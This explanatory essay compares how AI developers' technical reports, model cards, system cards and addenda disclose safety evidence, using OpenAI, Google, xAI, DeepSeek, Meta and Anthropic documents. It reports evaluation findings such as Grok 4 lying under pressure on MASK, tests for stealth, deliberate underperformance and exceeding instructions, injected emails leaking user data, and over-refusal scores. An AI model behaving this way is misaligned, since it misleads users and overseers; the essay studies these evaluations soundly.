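# Technical Reports, Model Cards, System Cards and Addenda: How the Type of Document Shapes What AI Developers Say About Safety

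## The document types and how to tell them apart

When a company releases a new artificial intelligence model, it usually publishes documents describing how well the model performs, how the company tested it for dangers, and what protections are in place. These documents go by several names, including technical report, model card, system card and addendum. Some companies also publish a separate report on the most severe risks, and for a minor release a company may publish nothing new. People outside the company depend on these documents because they can rarely inspect a commercial model themselves. No common standard defines the names, so readers who go by the name alone will often expect the wrong contents.

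OpenAI, for example, published two safety documents on 3 September 2026, the day it released GPT-6 Astra. The first, *Safety overview* (2026), announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore strengthened its protections against harmful use. The second document was the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its section on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

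### Basic terms

Frontier developers such as OpenAI train models at or near the limit of current capability. They commonly have a safety framework, a standing policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic (which makes Claude) has the Responsible Scaling Policy, and xAI (which makes Grok) has the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. A framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability, such as "Critical" in cybersecurity, that call for stronger safeguards.

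To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, the developer runs evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, xAI tested Grok 4.20 on CyBench, a set of hacking puzzles that the model has to solve from start to finish without hints. Grok 4.20 solved 53% of them, and the older Grok 4 solved 43%. A safeguard is any measure that reduces risk. Developers can build safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests, or add them outside the model by filtering what users type or limiting who gets access.

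Some releases build on an existing model. A point release is an updated version within a model family, such as Claude Fable 5.1, which followed Claude Fable 5. A developer may also add a high-compute mode, which uses more computation on each answer and often has its own name, such as "Pro" or "Deep Think". These releases raise the question of how much new documentation a developer owes its readers.

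### The five types

This table gives the usual case for each type. The lengths are rough.

| Type | What it describes | Intended reader | What triggers publication | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | How the developer built a model and how well it performs | Researchers and engineers | A new model or model family | Tens of pages, sometimes about a hundred |
| Model card | One trained model: its intended uses, limits and test results | Developers who may build on the model | Release of a trained model | One or two pages as first proposed, often several more now |
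| System card | A model together with the safeguards and product around it | Safety researchers, policymakers, customers | A major release | Dozens of pages to more than 300 |
| Addendum | What has changed since an earlier card | Readers who have the earlier card | A new feature, mode or point release | A few pages to a few dozen |
| Framework report | Severe risks, assessed under the safety framework | Safety specialists and regulators | A fresh assessment, at a release or on a schedule | Tens of pages or more |

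One type of document can contain another. OpenAI (2023) wrote that its GPT-4 technical report "includes an extensive system card". Willison (2023), a software developer who blogs about AI, gave the report's length as 98 pages on the day it came out. The system card starts on page 41, so it takes up more than half of the report. Google's *Model Cards* likewise says that a model card may appear within a technical report.

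Other types depend on a document that the reader has to find elsewhere. When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, it published an addendum to the existing GPT-4o card. OpenAI described the addendum's subject as the "marginal risks", meaning the risks that image generation added to those of the existing model. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and its sibling Mythos 5.1, Anthropic refers readers to a separate Risk Report of August 2026 for the reasoning behind one of its risk ratings.

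### Where the names come from

The model card came first. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which they presented at a conference in January 2019. They were reacting to systems such as commercial face detectors, whose biases came to light only after release, when the people affected complained. A model card was to be a record of one to two pages in nine sections, from basic details of the model to caveats, with test scores broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type. The paper's two sample cards covered a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments.

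Meta extended the idea of a model card to whole systems in February 2022, in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022). It argued that a card for one model gives an incomplete picture when a product combines many. The same image classifier, for example, might flag harmful posts in one system and recommend posts in another. Meta's pilot card explained how Instagram ranks a user's feed. OpenAI applied the idea to its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and to GPT-4 in March 2023. In a footnote, OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* credits earlier model cards and system cards, citing Mitchell's paper, Meta's post and OpenAI's own DALL·E 2 document. The footnote also explains that the "system" includes "use policies, access controls, and monitoring for abuse".

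OpenAI kept Meta's term but wrote a different kind of document. Procope, Cheema and colleagues, in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, had designed the system card for Meta as an interactive guide, with a diagram of the components, links to a model card for each model, and a worked example whose input the reader could change. The GPT-4 card instead describes what could go wrong with GPT-4, from privacy to weapons, and what OpenAI had done about it. Meta kept using the term in its own way, and in June 2023 it published 22 system cards about how Facebook and Instagram choose what people see (Meta, 2023), so both meanings were in use that summer.

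### Why the names are unreliable

OpenAI has used two names for its analysis of DALL·E 2's risks. The research paper behind the product, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), discusses risk only briefly and refers readers to this separate analysis. OpenAI later cited the analysis as "DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations", but its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) links to it under the name DALL·E 2 "System Card", and the linked file is named system-card.md.

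xAI managed to use both names for one document. The file that it published for Grok 4.20 has "model card" in its file name. The title on the first page is "Grok 4.20 System Card", which is also how it appears in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April. Two paragraphs later the text reads "In this model card, we assess the safety profile of Grok 4.20". The contents do not settle the matter either. At eight pages, references included, and with a list of supported languages and intended uses, it resembles a model card. But xAI also covers an input filter and a mode in which several agents work together, which is system card material, and the last part assesses weapons-related and hacking capabilities under the company's safety framework, as a framework report would.

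Readers, like developers, use these names inconsistently. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, defines system cards as "technical reports". A review titled *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* calls Anthropic's system card a "200+ page model card". *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) counts Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" for its Copilot products as equivalent to system cards. OpenAI did once choose between the names on principle, calling the document for its downloadable gpt-oss models a model card because other people would build the systems around them. Laws add other terms, which a later section covers.

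A US government agency looked at what was behind the names in 2024. In NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration noted that developers often claim to follow the recommendations of Mitchell and colleagues, and that the results nevertheless "vary significantly in breadth and depth of content". Its examples mostly concern training data:

- Google's model card for PaLM 2 discussed intended uses and known limitations but gave little detail on training data. Google had published no document at all for Bard, the chatbot that ran on the model.
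- Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, with 67% from one web collection and 4.5% from the code site GitHub. The card for Llama 2 mentioned only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources".
- OpenAI declined, in the GPT-4 report, to give further details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method.
- BigScience, an open research project, gave its BLOOMZ model a concise model card, a detailed card for the dataset and a technical paper.

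The LLaMA pair is the most informative example, because the developer, model family and document type stayed the same while the contents shrank. NTIA concluded that readers cannot easily "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns." When a document contains little about a subject, they cannot tell whether the developer withheld the information or never had it. These examples are old and offer little information about testing for severe risks, but the unevenness has lasted. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared the documents for five newer models and again found major differences in scope and depth. Meta's documentation for Llama 4 emphasized environmental footprint and model compression, among other topics, while OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety sections of the five.

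Length is not a much better guide to a document's type. The Grok 4.20 document has eight pages and the Claude Fable 5 document has 319, according to the count in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, yet both have "System Card" on the front.

### Four questions that classify a document

Sorting these documents by function is more useful than sorting them by label. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, an essay for people who review AI products before buying them, argues that readers should ask which model and configuration the evidence concerns, whatever the document is called. Four questions cover most of what matters for safety: what the developer tested, which safeguards were on, how much of the evidence is new, and which decision the document supports.

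Developers' tests often cover less than the product name suggests. The GPT-4 card concerns two versions of the model, an early one that could follow instructions and the one OpenAI launched, and it excludes image input and custom fine-tuning (extra training that adapts the model to a particular use). xAI ran its chat refusal tests on both the single-agent and multi-agent modes of Grok 4.20, but it published only single-agent results for malicious tasks that require tools, resistance to hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads, and weapons-related knowledge. Outside testers worked on an early snapshot. Users of the multi-agent mode therefore have rather little evidence about that mode.

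The meaning of a test result can depend on which safeguards were in place. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Grok 4.20 scored 54% against a human baseline of 22%. xAI measured this before applying safeguards, so the figure shows what the model is capable of. In the same document, xAI reports that the model answered 0% of harmful requests in ordinary chat after being trained to refuse. The model may therefore have the knowledge to help with a harmful request but refuse to share it. Anthropic (2026) used a single card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, "two configurations" of one model. Fable has additional filters, so a result on raw ability may hold for both, but the card has to specify which configuration was tested for resistance to misuse.

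Readers need to separate new evidence from inherited content, which is safety information that a document supplies by referring to an earlier one. Addenda inherit content openly, but full-length cards can inherit it too. The risk assessment summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, starts by comparing the model with Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had rated very low. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning properties. This argument is reasonable, and Anthropic also ran new tests on Opus 5, but the July conclusion depends partly on the earlier one. In the later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so anyone relying on the July card should check whether the Fable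 5 rating still holds. A reused test can still produce new evidence, as when xAI scored Grok 4.20 on the refusal test it had built for Grok 4.

OpenAI wrote that the GPT-4 card focused on safety problems in order to "motivate further work in safety measurement, mitigation, and assurance". The card did not try to show that the model was below a fixed limit. A document written under a safety framework has to support the more definite claim that the developer may release this model with these safeguards. xAI's case for Grok 4.20 is largely comparative. The company judged that, with safeguards, the model does not pose significantly more risk than earlier generations, and its hacking scores do not exceed those of the best existing models. This comparison is relevant to whether another release makes the world more dangerous, provided the existing models were an acceptable baseline. A hospital deciding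 whether to use Grok 4.20 in diagnosis also needs to know how well the model would do, and xAI's eight-page document contains no test of that. It warns against such uses without human oversight and expert validation.

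## Technical reports written like research papers

Technical reports have the least to do with the decision to release a model of all the document types, because developers write them for other researchers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) defines technical reports as "similar to academic papers" that describe a model's capabilities, limitations and benchmark performance. Google intends model cards to cover mitigations and safety performance. Developers don't always keep to this division, and the share of a technical report's pages that covers safety ranges from none to half or more.

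### What each part lets a reader check

A report usually starts with the architecture, meaning the design of the network. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models, describes this in detail. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the size of the larger model, V4-Pro, as 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), of which 49 billion are active at a time. It also includes equations for the new components. One component controls how signals pass between layers. DeepSeek restricts a matrix to non-negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to one, so that multiplying by the matrix can never enlarge the signal. A reader who knows some linear algebra can confirm this, and an engineer can build the component. Google gives less detail in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). It names the same general design, a "mixture of experts" in which only part of the network runs for each piece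 of text, but does not give the model's size.

Sections on training data are usually thinner. Google covers the data for Gemini 2.5's main training phase in one paragraph. It says the data includes web documents, code, images, audio and video up to January 2025, but not which sources it used or in what proportions. Data sections also help readers interpret the benchmark scores, because test questions can leak into the training data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's first major reasoning model, describes deleting any text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question. This removed about six million texts in mathematics alone, though DeepSeek concedes that reworded questions could still get through. Readers can judge whether this procedure was sensible, but they cannot repeat it without the data.

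The training method is often the most useful part. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, a kind of automated trial and error. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and a simple rule scores each one, for example by whether the final number is correct. The algorithm then compares the scores within the group. An answer with score $r_i$, in a group of $G$ answers, gets the weight

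$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes answers that beat the group average more likely and the others less likely. DeepSeek also gives the learning rate and the number of training steps, and it estimates the cost at about $294,000, based on assumed rental prices and excluding the base model. Another laboratory can use these details to try to reproduce the result.

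The method section also contains some safety information. DeepSeek trained a separate scoring model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and used rewards from such models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. These details describe how DeepSeek tried to make R1 safe, but not how well it succeeded.

Benchmark results are the easiest part to check if the test is public and the model is available. The safety section, if there is one, usually comes near the end, and there is no convention for what it should contain. The reports on GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, for example, differ widely in how they cover safety.

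### GPT-4: a paper without the method

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) looks like a research paper but leaves out details needed to reproduce the work, such as the model's size and training method. OpenAI withheld these details because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. It planned to share further technical details with additional third parties, who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

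The main research result that OpenAI did present concerns prediction. It trained much smaller models and fitted a curve to their results:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here $L$ is the model's final error in predicting text, $C$ is the computation used in training, and $c$ is the part of the error that more computation cannot remove. The small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, yet the curve predicted GPT-4's error accurately. OpenAI considered this relevant to safety because a developer that can forecast a model's abilities can prepare for them.

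Outsiders cannot check this result because OpenAI measured the error on its own internal code and scaled the graph so that GPT-4's computation equals 1, which hides the real amount. OpenAI also predicted scores on HumanEval, a public set of programming problems, and gave readers more information about those predictions. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions worked well for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

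The GPT-4 report is strong on safety mainly because it contains the system card, which OpenAI placed after the appendix.

### Gemini 2.5: research and severe risks together

Google, which publishes one technical report per model family, wrote safety into the Gemini 2.5 report of June 2025 as an ordinary section. The section takes up about twenty of the roughly forty pages before the references. Its results include:

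- **Harmful content.** Google had other Gemini models attack each model automatically. The rate of dangerous-content violations was 24.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, down from 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.
- **Hidden instructions.** In a simulated email assistant, an attacker's message tried to make the model send out a user's private data. Google used three methods to develop such messages. The best message from each succeeded against 2.5 Pro in 61.4%, 63.8% and 30.8% of cases, all lower than for 1.5 Pro.
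- **Memorized data.** Google sampled over 700,000 training documents to see whether the models would reproduce them. It found no personal information in the text that they had memorized.
- **Severe risks.** About nine pages cover weapons, hacking, automated AI research and deception, the four areas in Google's safety framework.

Google's report is written like a research paper, but its severe-risk pages contain useful information of the kind that other developers put in a system card or framework report. Google found that 2.5 Pro had reached none of its capability thresholds. However, the model did reach a lower "alert threshold" for helping with cyberattacks, which Google uses as an early warning. It solved 6 of 12 hacking challenges set at the level of an experienced professional. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

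Readers still need to check which model version each result covers. Google ran its deception tests on a preview from March. Outside testers tested a preview from May, but not the final version of 2.5 Pro or any of the smaller Flash models. Google's overall conclusion covers versions up to 17 June.

A technical report can also go out of date quickly. In its June technical report, Google said that 2.5 Pro had not reached its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On 1 August, Google published the model card for Deep Think, a high-compute mode in the same family, and reported that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for such weapons. Google said it needed more study to decide whether Deep Think had reached the full threshold, and added safeguards as a precaution.

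### DeepSeek-R1 before and after peer review

DeepSeek first published *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025 as a preprint, a paper that has not been peer reviewed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, found no content on safety evaluations in its 22 pages.

In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the DeepSeek-R1 preprint, titled *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Its supplement includes a safety report of about 11 pages and a chapter on training details of about 20 pages, nearly the length of the whole preprint.

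Peer review led to at least some of the new material. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek responded to reviewers by clarifying what data it had used and how safe the model was, and by describing the model in less human terms. The later version discloses that some web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it included these answers unintentionally.

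The safety report describes a filter on DeepSeek's own service. If the filter finds certain keywords in a user's message, it sends the conversation to another DeepSeek model, which checks the answer against a list of rules and can have it withdrawn. DeepSeek tested R1 with and without this filter on 1,120 questions of its own, covering 28 topics in Chinese and English. A version of GPT-4o judged the answers, and in a sample its verdicts matched human judges' more than 95% of the time.

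| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 without the filter | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% |

The first row matters most to anyone who downloads R1, because the filter does not come with the model. DeepSeek recommends that other companies build a similar filter and publishes the instructions it gives to the checking model. The filter made an even bigger difference on HarmBench, a public test of whether models refuse harmful requests, where it raised R1's score from 35.0% to 89.3% (higher is safer). DeepSeek attributes R1's weakness on this test to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, so the low score does not mean that R1 handles requests about weapons equally badly.

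The safety report contains little about severe risks. In its ethics statement, DeepSeek acknowledges that users could trick R1 into producing plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. It also warns that further training could weaken a public model's protections. Yet the safety report covers only the filter, public benchmarks, DeepSeek's own questions, performance across languages and resistance to such tricks. These all concern whether the model gives an unacceptable answer, and none measures how much R1 would help someone trying to build a weapon or break into a network.

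The *Nature* editorial *Bring us your LLMs* (2025) treated the episode as a model for other developers and argued that peer review is good for AI models. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* introduces a critical review of the paper in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, which objected to opaque disclosure of the training data and limited safety evaluations. Both views seem fair to me, because peer review produced a substantial safety report where there had been none, but the report left out the most serious risks.

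### Newer reports from Chinese developers

DeepSeek did not repeat the exercise for V4. The *DeepSeek-V4* report devotes about 30 pages to architecture, computing infrastructure and training, then about nine to benchmark results, including tests of Chinese writing, web search, office work and coding. The table of contents lists no section on safety or dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning is only three to six months behind the best models, so the lack of such a section matters more than it might for a weak model.

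Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, published a report on its GLM-4 model in 2024. The Future of Life Institute counted 12.5 pages, one of them on safety evaluations, and found no tests related to biological or chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research or scheming. The 11 pages in the R1 supplement, which DeepSeek wrote for a journal, are therefore the exception among these reports.

### Why the form favours method over deployment risk

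A research paper makes a claim about a method, and its evidence has to support that claim. DeepSeek's main claim about V4 is that its new design handles very long inputs efficiently. With an input of a million tokens (word fragments), V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that the older V3.2 needed. Equations and benchmark scores are good evidence for this claim. A test of whether V4 could help someone plan an attack would be irrelevant to it, so the paper can support its claim without one.

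Deployment risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as who has access and whether anyone is watching for misuse. Google's protections for Deep Think include monitoring how people use it and disabling abusive accounts. This information would help someone assess the risk of the release, although a researcher trying to reproduce the model wouldn't need it.

Tests for severe risks are also hard to publish in a form that others can repeat. Google withholds some test questions from its own model developers so they cannot tune the model to the test. In the Deep Think card, it declined to describe the weapons scenarios behind its evaluations, to prevent misuse. The Gemini 2.5 report bases its conclusions about weapons partly on public multiple-choice tests and partly on experts' judgments of answers that outsiders cannot read.

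Finally, a paper can be finished after the model is released. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and took many of the scores in its safety report from a public website in April. Those scores can inform R1's current users, but they did not affect the decision to release it.

### Can outsiders do the testing instead?

Developers who publish their models' weights (the trained parameters) can argue that outsiders don't need a safety section because they can run the tests themselves. R1 partly supports this argument. DeepSeek took its scores on four of the six public safety benchmarks from HELM, an independent testing platform at Stanford. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, DeepSeek also let outside scientists examine its models for the *Nature* publication. Anyone with enough computing power can test R1 without the filter, or retrain it to see how easily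 the protections can be removed. Google's outside testers could only send prompts to Gemini 2.5 Pro and read its answers, although they could turn safety filters down or off.

Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the R1 paper, told Scientific American that if developers do not share much of their process, "it becomes very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks".

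The argument works best for behaviour that is easy to measure, such as bias or a failure to refuse. Severe risks take more effort to assess. To assess Gemini 2.5 Pro's chemical and biological risks, an outside group assembled experts in biology, chemistry and logistics, who played attackers and used the model to draw up a plan. The group then graded the plan for scientific and practical feasibility. Others can attempt such a study if a model's weights are published, but they would have to find the experts and money themselves, and they are under no obligation to do it.

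A more basic problem is that, unless the developer gives them early access, outsiders can start testing only once the weights are public, when people already have copies that the developer cannot take back. A developer that finds a serious danger before release can still add safeguards or keep the weights private.

Outside tests of the weights also reveal little about the products people use. In *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu thanks 21 companies and services that run the model for customers, including Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Each can add its own filters and monitoring, or none, so a customer who wants to know how well a particular service resists misuse needs a test of that service.

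## Short model cards with fixed fields

A company that builds a product on another developer's model often needs to look up facts such as what the model accepts as input, which uses the terms forbid and where the model tends to fail. Model cards suit this purpose because the developer fills in the same headings each time. Google's *Explore a model card* groups the fields into a summary of the model, its usage and limitations, its implementation (the hardware and software used for training) and its evaluation. A reader can compare two models by looking under the same heading in both cards.

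Fixed fields also make cards quick to produce. Google's index lists 53 cards, 14 of them dated between 21 July and 5 November 2026. The cards cover music generators, robotics models and small models that anyone can download, as well as the main Gemini models.

The disadvantage of a template is that it reflects what its designers expected to report. A developer that finds an odd behaviour that fits no heading has to put it in a loosely related field or leave it out. Readers can also look under the wrong heading. In the card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model of late 2025, the "Known Limitations" field lists false statements, slow responses and the date the model's knowledge ends. Two pages later, under a different heading, Google gives the model's "main risks" as vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) and a possible decline in quality over long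 conversations.

### Gemini 3 Pro, field by field

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has eight pages and eight main headings. Google introduced it as more informative than its earlier cards.

| Field | What Google discloses | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model Information | A new model, not a modified older one; accepts up to a million tokens of text, images, audio and video; mixture-of-experts design | Number of parameters |
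| Model Data | Types of data, including web pages, licensed material, data from users of Google products and AI-generated text; types of filtering | Named sources and proportions |
| Implementation and Sustainability | Google's own chips and two software tools | Number of chips, training time, energy use |
| Distribution | Six products and services that offer the model | Whether safeguards differ between them |
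| Evaluation | Benchmark scores | Detailed methods, which are on a separate web page |
| Intended Usage and Limitations | Suitable tasks, general weaknesses, forbidden uses | How often each weakness appears |
| Ethics and Content Safety | Types of testing, six content policies, changes in test scores | Actual failure rates and number of test prompts |
| Frontier Safety | Results in five areas of severe risk | Fuller evidence, which is in a separate framework report |

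Some of these fields contain little that is specific to Gemini 3 Pro. Under sustainability, for example, Google says that its chips are efficient and that this fits its commitment to operate sustainably, but gives no figure for energy. Under a similar heading in its Llama 4 card, Meta gives the processor hours used in training and estimates the resulting emissions. Developers have to write something under each heading, but they still decide how much.

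The severe-risk table is the most specific part of the card. Gemini 3 Pro reached none of the capability thresholds that Google calls "Critical Capability Levels". In cybersecurity, it solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in Google's older test set, compared with 6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it solved none of the 13 challenges in a newer set from start to finish. These results put it, like Gemini 2.5 Pro, above the lower alert threshold but below the Critical Capability Level.

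Google also gives counts for misalignment. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges in situational awareness, which test whether a model can work out facts about its own circumstances, and 1 of 4 in stealth. Google gives its result for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons only in words, so readers can't tell how close the model came to the threshold. It found the model's information accurate and occasionally usable, but generally not new, complete or detailed enough to help an attacker significantly.

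Google gives the safety results for Gemini 3 Pro's Deep Think mode in two sentences, one on content safety and one on severe risks. It describes both sets of results as "consistent with the original Gemini 3 Pro assessment". The previous Deep Think had its own card, where Google reported that the model had reached an alert threshold for weapons. Separate scores for the new mode would have let readers check whether Deep Think still differed from the standard model.

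### Safety scores without failure rates

In the field for content safety, Google gives the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro on five automated tests. It calls the figures "absolute" changes, meaning percentage points.

| Test | Change | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of text answers | −10.4% | Fewer violations |
| Safety across languages | +0.2% | Slightly more violations |
| Safety of answers about images | +3.1% | More violations |
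| Tone of refusals | +7.9% | Better tone |
| Unjustified refusals | +3.7% | Probably worse |

A minus sign means an improvement in the first row and a plus sign means an improvement in the fourth, so readers depend on Google's colour coding, which is green for improvements and red for regressions. The last row is confusing even with the colours. An increase in unjustified refusals would be bad, but Google describes the test as measuring the model's ability to respond to borderline prompts, and an increase in that would be good. Google probably counts the change as a regression, because it labels it "non-egregious", a label it otherwise uses only for the two safety tests that got worse.

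Google summarizes the table by writing that Gemini 3 Pro "outperforms Gemini 2.5 Pro across both safety and tone". That is a generous reading, since results on two of the three safety tests got worse, though one only slightly. Google's staff reviewed the losses by hand and judged them overwhelmingly false alarms or minor violations, but Google doesn't say how many answers they reviewed.

The more serious problem is that a change cannot tell a reader how often the model fails. Suppose that each safety score is the share of test prompts that lead to a forbidden answer. Then

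$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + d$$

where $r_{\text{old}}$ is the failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro, $r_{\text{new}}$ is that of Gemini 3 Pro, and $d$ is the difference between them. Google publishes only $d$. For text answers, $d$ is −10.4 points, so the old rate must have been at least 10.4%, but the new one could be anything from 0% to 89.6%. For answers about images, $d$ is +3.1 points. If the old rate was 1%, failures have roughly quadrupled to 4.1%. If it was 30%, they have risen by about a tenth, to 33.1%. The card is compatible with both.

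Readers cannot work out the missing rate from other documents. Google improved its tests before assessing Gemini 3 Pro and warns that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Even if an early card gave a starting rate, adding the changes reported in later cards would not produce a valid figure. The 24.3% violation rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Google's technical report came from a different test.

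Relative scores are useful to a customer deciding whether to switch from Gemini 2.5 Pro, who mainly wants to know whether safety got better or worse. Developers also tend to choose test prompts that are likely to provoke failures, so the test failure rate would probably be much higher than the rate in everyday use, and a newspaper might report it without this context. But someone choosing between Gemini and another company's model, or deciding whether Gemini is safe enough for children, needs a failure rate. Google could have published one with a note about how it chose the prompts.

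### Gemini 4 Argon: a card beside a long report

Kavukcuoglu (2026), a senior executive at Google, announced the company's next flagship model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September 2026, then announced its general release on 13 October. The model card is also dated 13 October in Google's index.

Gemini 4 Argon differs most clearly from Gemini 3 Pro in how much safety material Google published alongside the model card. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long. The Gemini 3 Pro card has one line on jailbreaks, whereas the Argon report has about five pages on resistance to them, with separate parts for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological harm. The Gemini 3 Pro card covers misalignment in one row of a table, while the Argon report has a chapter of roughly thirty pages on loss of control, which means people no longer being able to direct or stop an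 AI system.

The Gemini 3 Pro card has no separate field for some subjects in the Argon report, including whether the model notices that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms, and whether it cheats on tasks or goes beyond its instructions. Google also assessed Argon against "Tracked Capability Levels", a second set of levels that it has added to its safety framework. The severe-risk table in the Gemini 3 Pro card has a column only for critical capability levels. For a model like Argon, then, readers can look up basic facts in the card and find evidence about severe risks in the long report.

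### Why OpenAI published a model card for gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss document of August 2025 covers two downloadable models. OpenAI called it a model card because other people would build the systems around the models and make their own decisions about safety. The card could describe the models, but not the filters, monitoring or access rules that other companies had yet to choose.

Despite its narrower name, the gpt-oss card is some thirty pages long and includes many of the tests that OpenAI runs for its own products. OpenAI measured whether the models refuse forbidden requests, resist jailbreaks, and follow a developer's instructions when a user's message conflicts with them. It also tested for false statements and social bias, and assessed the larger model for severe risks in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

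OpenAI added a test that matters especially for downloadable models, because a hostile user could retrain them to remove refusals or teach them dangerous skills. It simulated such an attack by training copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then measured the results. Even these copies did not reach the "High" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. Outside experts reviewed the method before the release.

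This is better evidence about the risks of releasing weights than a test of the unmodified model would be. But it only estimates what attackers could do with the techniques available in 2025, and attackers can keep trying with better ones.

### Llama 4 and Grok 4

Meta's Llama 4 models have downloadable weights too, but Meta published much less about severe risks. Meta writes in its card that experts designed tests of whether Llama 4 could help people carry out chemical or biological attacks, but it gives no results. For cyberattacks, Meta concludes that the models do not plausibly enable catastrophic outcomes, without giving any scores. Unlike OpenAI, Meta does not report retraining its model as an attacker would. When Google published its delayed card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Fortune (2025) compared its length and detail with those of the Llama 4 card and noted that AI safety experts had criticized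 both.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is also short but contains many more numbers. With safeguards removed, Grok 4 scored 60% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments when xAI used the version for businesses, and 71% with the version for consumers. Human experts scored 22%. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the two versions scored 47% and 44%, against 38% for experts. xAI responded by adding filters for requests related to biological and chemical weapons. It did not test radiological or nuclear capabilities, on the grounds that governments restrict the relevant information and closely monitor the materials.

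| Card | Length | Published | Severe-risk content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 pages | With the model | Results in five areas, some as counts and some only in words |
| gpt-oss | About 30 pages | With the models | Tests in three areas, including tests of copies retrained for misuse |
| Llama 4 | One web page | With the models | Short descriptions of tests, no scores |
| Grok 4 | 7 pages and references | Six weeks after the model | Scores for biology, chemistry, hacking and persuasion |

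xAI's card was less useful because it came late. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and the card is dated 20 August. For six weeks, customers were using a model with expert-level knowledge of virology without access to these results or xAI's account of its filters.

xAI's figures also have the opposite gap from Google's. Google gave the change without the rate, and xAI often gave the rate without the change. Honesty is an example. xAI used a set of 1,000 questions called MASK, in which a tester first puts the model in a situation where lying would be useful, then asks separately what it believes, and compares the two answers. Grok 4 contradicted its own beliefs 43% of the time. xAI writes that instructing the model to be honest sharply reduces deception, but it does not publish the rate without the instruction. A reader therefore knows that Grok 4 lied often under pressure and can't judge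 how much the safeguard helped.

xAI says "third-party testing" showed that Grok 4's ability to carry out a complete cyberattack was below that of a human professional, but it doesn't name the tester or give a score for that comparison, so this reassurance is even harder to check.

### Is a short card good enough?

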